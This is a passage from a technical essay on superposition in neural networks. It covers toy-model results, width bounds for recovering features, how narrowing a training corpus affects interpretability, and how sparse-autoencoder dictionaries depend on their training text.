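A real language model stores features for later layers and also computes with them, so we can't tell from either toy model which behavior to expect. Shi and colleagues caution that the kurtosis threshold depends on the assumptions and loss of this model. The finding that extra features stop mattering also comes from a particular model.

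The two models also differ in how many features overlap with one another, even when capacity is the same. The autoencoder tends to form small groups, such as pairs. Scherlis and colleagues point out that one could then choose axes on which each neuron mixes only a few features. Their own network puts all the overlapping features into one large group, so its neurons mix many features whatever axes one chooses. An auditor would find the second network much harder to label, even if both had the same number of features per dimension.

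### From features to neurons

The hidden layer of the original autoencoder has no privileged basis, so it cannot show whether individual neurons are readable. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with 10 features and 5 neurons. Each feature was three-quarters as important as the one before it. At each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

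The data contained ten features at every value of p. When p was at least about 0.5, all five neurons were monosemantic. Between 0.2 and 0.5, three neurons still had one feature each, while the other two shared three features. Only one monosemantic neuron remained at 0.12, and there were none at 0.08 or below.

This network had little use for its hidden ReLU, because it only had to copy its input. Elhage and colleagues write that it will avoid using the ReLU if given any chance, for example by using positive biases to keep its neurons in the range where ReLU has no effect. They therefore designed a task that requires the operation. The network receives features that can be positive or negative, between −1 and 1, and must output their absolute values. It computes

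h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The simplest solution uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One neuron responds to positive values and the other to negative values. With three features and six neurons, the trained network found exactly this solution.

The main experiment used 100 features and 40 neurons, with each feature 20 per cent less important than the one before. Only p varied:

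| p | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | All monosemantic |
| 0.1 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number highly polysemantic, for features of low importance |
| 0.01 | More polysemantic neurons |
| 0.003 | The polysemantic neurons mix more features |
| 0.001 | All highly polysemantic |

Elhage and colleagues judged by eye how polysemantic each neuron was, so the boundaries are rough. But every neuron was readable in the network at one end of the table and none was in the network at the other, even though both had 40 neurons and were trained on the same 100 features. The number of features in the data therefore could not have been used to predict which network would be readable.

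The readable network also handled fewer features. If each neuron serves one feature and each absolute value needs two neurons, 40 neurons can compute at most 20 absolute values exactly, so at p = 0.3 the network had to leave out most of the 100 features. Its neurons were easy to read because it left those features out, even though the data contained them.

Elhage and colleagues see a similar pattern in InceptionV1, an image classifier whose later layers have a larger fraction of polysemantic neurons. They suggest that later layers represent rarer things, since a floppy ear appears in fewer places than an edge. This would fit the toy model, but they did not measure how rare the features were.

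They also worked out how one of the absolute-value networks computes with shared neurons. Suppose a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and passes its activation on with weight 1/2 to A's output and weight 2 to B's. If B alone is present with the value −1, the neuron's activation is 0.5. B's output is then 1, which is correct, and A's is wrong by only 0.25. If A alone is present with the value 1, the activation is 2. A's output is correct, but B's is 4 when it should be 0. A second neuron responds to A and strongly lowers B's output, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. This arrangement favors A over B, because the network may now miss B when both are present.

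Many neurons in these networks had one primary feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had found the same pattern in language models. An auditor who labels neurons only from the inputs that activate them most would call such a neuron monosemantic and miss its other features.

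## A corpus cut from a hundred domains to one

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is present with a fixed probability, so data with more features also have more features active on each input, on average. With text, however, cutting a corpus to one domain reduces n, the number of features in the data, but may leave k, the number active on one input, unchanged. For example, if a council stops receiving letters about parking, the letters it receives about dogs don't become simpler.

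In an invented example, a corpus covers 100 equally common domains, such as dogs, parking and taxes, and each domain has 1,000 features that appear nowhere else. Every input belongs to one domain and contains 20 of that domain's features, chosen at random. A layer with m = 500 dimensions represents all 100,000 features. An engineer then deletes every input that isn't about dogs and trains a new network of the same width.

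| | 100 domains | 1 domain |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the data, n | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Features active on one input, k | 20 | 20 |
| Probability that a feature is active, p | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Features per dimension, n/m | 200 | 2 |

Narrowing the corpus removes 99 per cent of the features and makes each remaining one 100 times as common. It doesn't end superposition, because there are still twice as many features as dimensions. The example also favours narrowing by assuming that the broad layer stores every feature. If that layer had already dropped most of them, removing them from the data would reduce superposition less.

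### Labeling the neurons

Suppose the layer has a privileged basis and each feature's direction uses five neurons. An average neuron then responds to 1,000 features in the broad network and 10 in the narrow one. If each direction used more neurons, both numbers would grow, but their ratio would still be 100. Labeling a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it is far easier in the narrow network, although the neuron is still polysemantic.

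Much less changes on any single input. In both networks, the 20 active features use five neurons each, so the 500 neurons have an average of 0.2 active features each. Two active features are therefore about as likely to share a neuron as before. The neurons have shorter labels, but the values mixed together in them are no easier to separate.

### The width needed to recover the features

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Here the measurements are the layer's activations. As Garg and colleagues explain, suitable feature directions allow a decoder to recover every combination of k active features exactly if the width is at least a constant times

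k ln(n/k).

The decoder picks the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all the sets that would produce the observed activations.

Without the constant, the formula gives 20 × ln(5,000), or about 170, for the broad corpus and 20 × ln(50), or about 78, for the narrow one. The number of features falls by a factor of 100, but the required width falls only by a factor of 2.2 because it depends on the logarithm of the number of features. Each active feature has to be distinguished from 100 times fewer candidates, which reduces the result by ln(100), or about 4.6, per active feature.

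Even this overstates the benefit, because the formula allows any 20 of the 100,000 features to occur together, whereas an input in the example takes all 20 from one domain. There are about 2¹³⁸ ways to choose 20 of 1,000 dog features. The broad corpus has 100 times as many combinations, or about 2¹⁴⁵, far fewer than the 2²⁷¹ there would be if features from different domains could mix. A decoder that first identified the domain and then the features within it would solve nearly the same problem in both networks.

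### A fixed probability instead of a fixed count

Elhage and colleagues start from the same formula but arrive at a bound that looks much more favorable to narrowing:

m = Ω(−n(1 − S) log(1 − S))

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times". Since p = 1 − S, the lower bound on the width is proportional to np ln(1/p). At a fixed p, it grows in proportion to n.

The two versions agree once we substitute k = pn, the expected number of active features. They differ in what stays the same as n changes. In the toy models p is fixed, so a longer list of features means fuller inputs:

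| n | p | k | k ln(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 7,824 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 20 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 78 |

From the first row to the last, p stays constant and the required width falls a hundredfold. But the first row describes a corpus in which every input has 2,000 active features. An engineer who deletes 99 domains of ordinary text starts with a corpus closer to the second row.

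Elhage and colleagues call the linear growth good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition, because it prevents a layer from storing exponentially many features. But the limit on features per dimension is proportional to 1/(p ln(1/p)), so a layer can hold fewer features when each one is more common. Narrowing the corpus reduces the features per dimension from 200 to 2, and it also raises p from 0.0002 to 0.02, which lowers the limit by a factor of about 46. Dividing the hundredfold reduction in features by 46 gives the factor of 2.2 again.

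Simplifying the inputs can also reduce the required width. If the council kept all 100 domains but received letters with only 10 active features, the width would fall from 170 to 92, nearly as large a reduction as deleting 99 domains would give. A narrow domain with simple inputs would benefit from both effects.

### Interference between features

The compressed-sensing decoder solves a separate optimization problem for each input. A network's next layer and most monitoring tools use a cruder method, reading each feature along its own direction, so features with overlapping directions interfere with each other.

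Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the overlap. If all n directions have length 1, their squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least n(n − m)/m. To see why, consider the matrix WᵀW, which lists every overlap and has n ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of the squared entries, is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, and is then n²/m. Subtracting the diagonal leaves n²/m − n. Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the smallest possible average:

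(n − m)/(m(n − 1))

This average is 0.0020 for the broad network and 0.0010 for the narrow one. When n is much larger than m, the average is close to 1/m, the value for random directions, and adding more features hardly raises it. The broad layer has so many features that removing most of them barely changes the average.

If each active feature has the value 1 and the overlaps are as likely to be positive as negative, the squared interference on an absent feature averages 20 × 0.0020 = 0.040 before narrowing and 0.020 after. The typical size of the interference falls from 0.20 to 0.14, a modest gain for anyone reading a single known feature.

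Scanning for all active features at once seems to improve much more. Suppose a monitor flags every feature with a reading above 0.5. If the interference roughly follows a bell curve, the monitor raises about 600 false alarms per input in the broad network and about 0.2 in the narrow one. The broad network has 100 times as many absent features, and each is about 30 times as likely to cross the threshold.

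Most of this gain doesn't require retraining, however. The broad layer could spread the 1,000 dog directions as evenly as the narrow layer does, and do the same for every other domain. The average squared overlap would be 0.0010 within a domain and 0.0020 between domains, and the overall average would still be as low as possible. On a letter about dogs, nearly all the false alarms would come from features of other domains, and a monitor that ignored those domains would again raise only 0.2 false alarms.

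The monitor could also identify the domain by itself. If its threshold were raised to 0.8, it would still detect about 18 of the 20 active dog features, with about three false alarms scattered over the other 99 domains. But the monitor needs a list of the feature directions and the domain each belongs to. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, though one with 1,000 directions should be easier to compile than one with 100,000.

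### Decoders that must work on every input

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study the same kind of threshold mathematically. Their features are either on or off, and they use the decoder from the original toy model, ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The decoder succeeds on an input if its output is positive for exactly the active features.

This decoder succeeds with high probability if k is well below m/ln n, provided that features are active independently and at random and the directions are spread evenly enough. m/ln n is 43 for the broad corpus and 72 for the narrow one. Twenty active features are below both, but the 600 false alarms suggest that 20 isn't far enough below 43.

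Requiring the decoder to succeed on every combination of k features is much stricter, because some combinations push a reading in the same direction. Suppose every pair of directions has an overlap of size μ, positive or negative. In the worst case, k active features raise an absent feature's reading to kμ, while the other k − 1 lower a present feature's reading to 1 − (k − 1)μ. A threshold can separate the two only if (2k − 1)μ is less than 1. For such equiangular directions with n greater than m + 1, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the largest workable k is

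⌊½⌈√(m(n − 1)/(n − m))⌉⌋

If equiangular directions existed at the sizes in the example, the limit would be 11 active features before narrowing and 16 after. Both are below 20, so the decoder would misread some combination of at most 20 dog features even in the narrow network.

Garg and colleagues ask for more in one respect: their linear decoder must recover each feature's value to within an error ε. Interference from k features can reach kμ, so it is enough to keep every overlap below ε/k. Random directions achieve this when the width is of order ln(n)/μ², which gives their upper bound:

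m = O(k² ln(n)/ε²)

Dropping the constant and the error term leaves k² ln n, which is about 4,600 for the broad corpus and 2,800 for the narrow one. Narrowing the corpus lowers this by only 40 per cent, because the number of features again appears only inside a logarithm. Halving k would lower it by 75 per cent.

These figures give a sufficient width, which may be more than is necessary. Garg and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows as (k²/ln k) ln(n/k), but its conditions are hard to meet in a small example. With k = 20 and an error below 0.5, it applies only when n exceeds 160,000.

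A linear decoder's average error gives a different result. A bound that Shi and colleagues derive for uncorrelated, equally variable features implies that even the best linear decoder leaves at least (n − m)/n of the variance unexplained, which is 99.5 per cent in the broad network and 50 per cent in the narrow one. Each feature of the broad corpus is absent from 4,999 inputs in 5,000, so small errors on those inputs together outweigh the signal on the one input that contains it. As with the false alarms, much of the difference between the networks disappears if the decoder for dog features only has to work on letters about dogs.

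### Refilling the freed dimensions

The example so far assumes that the domain of dogs has exactly 1,000 features, both before and after the corpus is narrowed. Real domains have no obvious last feature. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing, and they often imagine an infinite list of features whose importance approaches zero. A network that stores only the most important features on such a list has more features to store whenever space becomes free.

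Narrowing the corpus also makes the remaining features more worth storing. A feature of one rare breed might appear in one in a million inputs in the broad corpus and one in 10,000 after the cut, so an error on that feature would contribute 100 times as much to the average training loss.

Suppose the most common feature of each domain appears in all of that domain's inputs, the second in half of them, the third in a third, and so on without end. The broad layer stores 5,000 features, the 50 most common from each domain. The narrow network might refill its dimensions with 5,000 dog features, or with only as many as keep k ln(n/k) at its old value, where n and k count only stored features.

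| | 100 domains | Dogs only, same number stored | Dogs only, same k ln(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog features stored | 50 | 5,000 | 630 |
| All features stored | 5,000 | 5,000 | 630 |
| Features per dimension | 10 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Stored features active on a dog letter | 4.5 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| k ln(n/k) | 32 | 57 | 32 |

If the network keeps the number of stored features constant, narrowing doesn't reduce superposition. If it keeps the required width constant, most of the reduction in superposition remains, even though the network now stores over 12 times as many features about dogs. Neither rule comes from an experiment, and a different distribution of frequencies would change the numbers.

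In both cases, interference among dog features could get worse. The broad layer stores only 50 of them, so they can all be at right angles, and then they would not interfere with one another on a letter about dogs. Neither 630 nor 5,000 directions can all be at right angles in 500 dimensions. Narrow training would have made the network represent dogs in more detail, but each detail would be harder to read.

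### Evidence from mixed training data

Language models seem to learn a domain's details only when it makes up enough of their training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with biographies of 320,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The researchers then tested whether a model could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

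A model with 70 million parameters answered almost nothing correctly when biographies made up 10 to 25 per cent of its training text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only once their share passed 30 per cent. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30 per cent or less of the text and 80 per cent accuracy when they made up 40 per cent.

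More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20 per cent, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still memorized almost none. Something other than a lack of examples therefore prevented it from learning them.

Gu and colleagues explain the result as a knapsack problem. A model has limited capacity, and each additional unit is best used wherever it reduces the total loss most. That is web text until biographies exceed a critical share of the data, and biographies after that. The critical share falls as models grow, because a larger model gains less from each further unit used for web text.

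As a remedy based on this explanation, the researchers deleted a random part of the biographies but kept the biographies' share of the training text constant, so the remaining people appeared more often. The model then memorized more biographies in total, even though there were fewer to learn. In a separate experiment, models learned to calculate the slope between two points only when examples of the task were common enough, so the effect isn't confined to memorized facts.

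Cutting a corpus to one domain raises that domain's share to 100 per cent. On this account, the network would use the freed capacity for details it had left out, as long as the domain had enough of them. But the experiments measured what whole models could recall and did not examine features or neurons. A model could store more facts in its weights without representing more features in any one layer.

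### Very common features

The refilling argument depends on the assumption that networks are more likely to give space to more common features. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, found an exception in autoencoders trained with two dimensions and five features that occurred at different frequencies. When all five features were equally important, the networks dropped the most common ones and stored rarer ones in superposition.

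Two comments on the post offer explanations. One is that a common feature needs more of a dimension to itself, so the same space may hold several rare ones. The other is that if a feature is present on nearly every input, the network can output its usual value through the bias without storing it. Jain considers the bias a possible explanation but wonders why the effect appeared only when the features were equally important.

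The bias explanation would matter once the corpus is narrowed. The feature "this letter is about dogs" is useful in a mixed corpus, but it is always true in a corpus of only dog letters, so storing it there serves no purpose. The more specific dog features in the example are still absent from 98 per cent of inputs, so the network is unlikely to drop them for this reason.

Unequal frequencies may also reduce how many features a layer stores. None of Jain's small networks represented all five features, although networks whose features are equally rare can do so. The comparison covers only a few artificial settings, and the level of sparsity may explain part of the difference. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe other experiments with unequal frequencies, where the directions of the more common features were spread at nearly equal angles. So common features aren't always left out, and the outcome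 probably depends on how common they are and how quickly the frequencies fall.

### Concept frequency in dictionaries

One could check for refilling by training a sparse autoencoder on the broad network and another on the narrow one, then comparing the features in their dictionaries (the sets of directions they learn). However, which features a dictionary contains also depends on how often concepts appear in the data. In 2024, researchers trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They looked for features representing individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that the larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts.

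A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept when the concept's frequency was roughly one divided by the number of features in use. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features were in use. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion features in use.

The rule predicts that a dictionary of fixed size will refill after the corpus is narrowed, whether or not the network does. Suppose the broad corpus mentions a breed once in 100 million tokens, always in letters about dogs. If those letters make up 1 per cent of the text, a corpus of them alone mentions the breed once in a million tokens. The dictionary size needed to find the breed therefore falls from about 100 million features to about a million. An auditor who trained a million-feature dictionary on each network could find the breed only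 in the network trained on the narrow corpus, even if both represented it equally well.

We can't separate the two explanations using the 2024 results, because the dictionaries' training data closely resembled the model's own. The results also show that a dictionary can lack features for facts the model can state. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

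Larger dictionaries also divide features more finely. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A dictionary trained on a narrow network might split one dog feature into dozens, even if the network had learned no new distinctions.

Counting features assumes there is a right level of detail. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a reason to think there may be one. It assumes that a layer's activations are sparse combinations of directions from a well-behaved dictionary, and compares that dictionary to a vocabulary. Informally, any vocabulary with one word fewer that still describes every situation perfectly must use twice as many words for some situation, so the loss of a genuine feature would be noticeable.

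This could help an auditor detect a dictionary that is too small. By itself, the result doesn't rule out a dictionary that is too large and splits one feature into several. It also describes an existing representation, so it can't show whether a network trained only on letters about dogs would learn the same dog features as one trained on everything.

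## Features that occur together, and dictionaries trained on medical text

In the example of a corpus with a hundred domains, each input contained a random selection of one domain's features. Real text has more structure. A letter about a vet's bill will probably also mention a pet, an illness and a price, and will rarely mention planning permission. Features like these come in bundles, and features from different bundles rarely occur together. This affects which directions a network uses to represent them, and how crowded the network looks to someone who studies only one domain.

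### Two bundles of ten features

Elhage and colleagues imagine an image classifier with one bundle of features for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). To imitate this, they use a single random draw per bundle to make its features either all present or all absent. Each present feature still takes its own random value between 0 and 1, so the features in a bundle remain distinct.

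Elhage and colleagues then trained their autoencoder on two bundles of ten features, with m = 10. The layer stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, so it was in superposition. But the ten directions within each bundle were nearly at right angles to one another, and the overlaps were between the bundles. The researchers call this arrangement a local almost-orthogonal basis.

A short calculation shows why the loss favours it. Suppose the network fills its ten dimensions with ten pairs of opposite directions. If a pair's features have the values a and b, the layer stores a − b, and the ReLU decoder misses each feature by the smaller of the two values. For random values between 0 and 1, the squared error averages 1/3 per pair. The network can pair features from different bundles or from the same bundle, and it could also drop ten features. If each bundle is active with probability p, independently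 of the other, the expected errors are:

| Arrangement | When errors occur | Expected error | At p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs across bundles | Both bundles are active | 10p²/3 | 0.008 |
| Pairs within a bundle | Either bundle is active | 10p/3 | 0.17 |
| Ten features dropped | A dropped feature is active | 10p/3 | 0.17 |

Pairing features within a bundle is no better than dropping half of them, because the two features in a pair always occur together and interfere. Pairing features from different bundles cuts the error twentyfold at p = 0.05. In a smaller run with two bundles of three features and m = 3, training often produced this arrangement, with each feature opposite one from the other bundle.

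Features that never occur together are even easier to store. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features in which at most one could be present at a time. The networks represented the two features as opposite directions, which would cancel only if both were present.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure of interference that accounts for how often features occur together. For on/off features with directions of length 1, it multiplies the overlap of two directions by the probability that both features are active. Two features that are never active together therefore have zero interference, however much their directions overlap. Even then, an active feature can raise or lower the reading of an absent one, and the decoder has to remove the error.

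Correlations also make the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the overlaps between class directions in networks that differ only in their random starting point. With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the overlaps in two networks had an average correlation of 0.17 when the classes were uncorrelated and 0.88 when they were globally correlated. Elhage and colleagues considered detecting polysemantic neurons by checking whether a neuron's combination of features recurs in other networks. If correlations in the data determine the combinations, the same polysemantic neuron may appear in every network, and this check would miss it.

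### The view from one domain

Suppose one of the two bundles contains features of letters about dogs and the other contains features of letters about taxes. A researcher who gives the network only dog letters sees ten active features in ten dimensions, all nearly at right angles. A second network of the same width, trained only on dog letters, could also give each of its ten features a separate dimension. The two networks would look almost the same on dog letters, although the first stores twice as many features.

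Researchers may therefore be able to get part of the benefit of narrow training by keeping the general model and narrowing the analysis instead. Elhage and colleagues point out that local bases would also justify methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by a few perpendicular directions of greatest variation. PCA isn't generally suited to layers in superposition.

The argument has limits. A local basis need not line up with the neurons, so the neurons can still be polysemantic within the domain. And the features of a domain can all be at right angles only if there are no more of them than the layer has dimensions. The domain of dogs in the earlier example had 1,000 features, twice as many as the layer had dimensions, so they could not all be at right angles.

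Elhage and colleagues examined what happens when a bundle does not fit by training networks with three pairs of correlated features and only two dimensions. When features were rare, the networks placed the two members of each pair side by side. As features became more common, the pairs began to merge:

| Probability p that a pair is active | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.05 | No pair merges |
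| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merges |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merge |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merge |
| Above 0.5 | The network behaves much like PCA |

A merged pair has a single direction, which represents the sum of its two features. The network no longer stores the difference between them.

This could mislead someone auditing a narrow model. Narrowing a corpus makes its remaining features more common, which causes merging in these runs. If leads and barking usually appear in the same letters, the network might store them as one feature. The auditor would find a tidy direction and a shorter list of features, but only because the network no longer represented leads and barking separately.

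### Features that help reconstruct one another

Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between features can help as well as cause errors. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on Wikipedia text, with one on/off feature for each of the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out function words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs.

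Written out for a single feature i, the autoencoder's output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal and the sum is interference from other features. If "December" usually appears near "Christmas", an overlap between their directions raises the estimate for "Christmas" when it should be high. The network can then give "Christmas" a shorter direction because related words supply the rest of the signal. When "December" appears without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias can remove the false signal.

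The clearest example is the word "Beatles", which the network hardly reconstructed when it appeared alone. In ordinary passages, the network explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", it reconstructed the word better than when the word appeared alone.

Overlap of this kind also makes some features easier to read. The directions for the twelve months overlapped and formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear together. A linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. In the two-feature calculation, where the features were independent, a linear decoder could explain only half of each feature's variance.

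Networks rely more on this strategy when they have few dimensions or when training penalizes large weights. Storing n features separately, with directions of length about 1, takes a total squared weight of about n. Exploiting the correlations can reduce the total to about m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is a tenfold reduction. Words with related meanings formed clusters in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding the penalty on large weights restored them.

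These clusters seem to contradict Elhage and colleagues' finding that features in a bundle tend to be at right angles. The difference is probably due to the data. In the bundles, fur and ears appear together but take independent values, so knowing one value doesn't help predict the other. Words, however, are either present or absent, and the presence of one is good evidence for another. Elhage and colleagues also found that correlated features move side by side when there is no room for right angles.

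So a general model may look less tidy on a single domain than the two-bundle experiment suggests, because its most closely related features may overlap most. Training a network only on that domain could reduce the overlap, whereas analysing only that domain in a general model would not. When Prieto and colleagues increased the width, the months moved towards right angles, while Roman numerals still overlapped. A network trained only on dog letters might likewise have room to separate features that a general network of the same width keeps in a cluster, unless it used that room for finer distinctions.

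### Neurons that look clean in one collection of text

An experiment on BERT, an older language model, shows how much the choice of text can change a neuron's apparent meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the model about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each collection, they looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most.

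On Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. The researchers used the same model in all these tests.

Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across the four collections, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Someone who had read only Quora questions could have given many of these neurons a single clear label.

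This supports the idea that narrowing the analysis makes a general model look cleaner. But the annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, about the same rate as for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT grouping similar sentences together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction may come from one such group, and so have something in common even if the direction has no meaning.

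A consistent set of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron is monosemantic, including in a model trained on a narrow dataset. If every input is about dogs, a neuron's top examples will tend to look related even if the neuron responds to several unrelated features. A fair test would compare them with the top examples for random directions in the same network.

### Medical dictionaries for a general model

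O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested a narrow analysis on a larger scale. They left Google's general language models Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b unchanged and trained sparse autoencoders on their layer 20 activations for medical text. The text consisted of about 195,000 examples, mostly exam questions, totaling roughly 50 million tokens. The autoencoders' dictionaries had between about 16,000 and 1 million directions.

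The researchers compared the medical dictionaries with GemmaScope, a public collection of dictionaries that other researchers had trained on broad text for the same models. On medical text, the medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance in the activations at every level of sparsity. Replacing the layer's activations with the medical dictionaries' reconstructions also damaged the language model's predictions less than using GemmaScope's reconstructions did.

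To see what the dictionaries missed, O'Neill and colleagues tried to predict each dictionary's error from the original activations with a linear map. A predictable error suggests the dictionary left out features it could have represented as directions. The medical dictionaries' errors were smaller and less predictable than GemmaScope's.

The medical dictionaries also look better in the examples of individual features. O'Neill and colleagues' examples from these dictionaries include features for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and injuries to the femur. Their GemmaScope examples include features for the word "often", forms of the verb "get", and the articles "a" and "an". For both sets, a language model described each feature in words, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted when the feature was active. The description of "often" scored 0.98 out of 1, higher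 than the 0.94 for taste sensations. A high score shows that a feature is easy to describe, but the feature may still be of no use to a doctor or an auditor.

Nobody had trained Gemma on medical text alone, so these gains came entirely from the analysis. Suppose a researcher trains a medical model, fits a dictionary to it using medical text, and finds that this dictionary does better than a general one for Gemma. Much of the difference could appear even if narrow training had done nothing to the network. To show that the narrow model is easier to read, the researcher would need to train both dictionaries on the same medical text.

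The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. Another group trained GemmaScope using its own procedure, so the training text is not the only difference between it and the medical dictionaries. In the comparison of how easy features were to describe, the medical dictionary for Gemma-2-9b had about 65,000 directions and the GemmaScope one about 32,000. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 49 million of their roughly 50 million tokens and drew the examples for judging features from the same collection, so the test text probably included some of the training text.

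The evidence doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. The medical dictionaries still left part of the activations unexplained, and nobody has a list of the model's true medical features to compare them with. The study also covers only one domain and one layer, and the researchers did not test the dictionaries on other kinds of text.

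### How dictionaries depend on their training text

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) made a more closely matched comparison in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two dictionaries on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using identical settings. Both had 32,768 directions and were trained on 400 million tokens, but one learned from chatbot conversations and the other from a broad collection of mostly web text. The table gives the share of variance each dictionary explained, with the average number of active directions in brackets.

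| Dictionary trained on | Tested on chat | Tested on broad text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% (57) | 74.2% (71) |
| Broad text | 75.4% (75) | 80.8% (63) |

Each dictionary explained about 6 percentage points more on its own kind of text, using fewer active directions, and about 6 points less on the other kind.

The differences were larger for a feature that matters to safety, the model's "refusal direction", which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues found that a single direction from the chat dictionary approximated it better than 32 directions from the broad dictionary. An auditor using only the broad dictionary might have concluded that the model had no clear feature for refusal.

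They also trained dictionaries on the base version of the model, which had not been trained as a chatbot. A base-model dictionary trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than a chat-model dictionary trained on broad text. For this task, the dictionary's training text mattered more than the version of the model. The result comes from one small model, with one dictionary for each combination of model version and text.

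Specializing a dictionary for one kind of text can make it worse on others. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) took a general dictionary for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and retrained it on United Nations debates. It then explained 85 per cent of the variance on debates, but the share it explained on general text fell from 72 to 52 per cent. The number of active directions per token on general text also rose from 50 to 81, so its descriptions of that text became less accurate and more complicated.

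Koriagin and colleagues avoided this drawback by keeping the general dictionary unchanged and training a second one, with only 1,024 directions, to predict the first one's errors in a chosen domain. Adding the two outputs raised the variance explained from 57 to 72 per cent on chemistry, from 46 to 73 on Russian text and from 69 to 77 on the debates. The scores on general text hardly changed. An auditor can apparently get much of the benefit of a specialized dictionary without giving up the general one.

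The choice of training text may also involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed features. In tests with GPT-2, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found higher precision (fewer false alarms) for dictionaries trained on text from the test's own domain, but higher recall (fewer misses) for those trained on general text. An auditor who needs a complete list of features has more reason to worry about misses.

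### Inputs from outside the domain

The two-bundle network shows why Elhage and colleagues do not think local bases are enough for safety. Suppose a letter contains both dog and tax features, all with the value 0.5. If the network stores them in opposite pairs, every pair cancels and all 20 readings are zero. A researcher who had studied only dog letters would have found ten clean directions and no sign of this cancellation.

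A network trained only on dog letters has no tax features to cancel its dog features, and a local basis for dogs covers everything it learned if the domain is as narrow as it seems. But its training data included no letters about taxes, so it was never trained to keep taxes from disturbing its dog features.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested explanations of narrow models on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on an artificial language made up only of correctly matched brackets, with 20 bracket types nested at most ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, a model had to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

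The researchers then simplified the part of the model that performs this search, as someone trying to understand it might do. They reduced the vectors that determine where it looks to as few as four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but often gave different answers on new ones, where the original still worked almost perfectly. An auditor relying on the simplified version would have underestimated what the original could do.

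Another simplification, which made the model attend only to the single most relevant bracket, matched the original well even on new patterns. But it had the opposite fault on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original and so would have hidden some of the original's mistakes.

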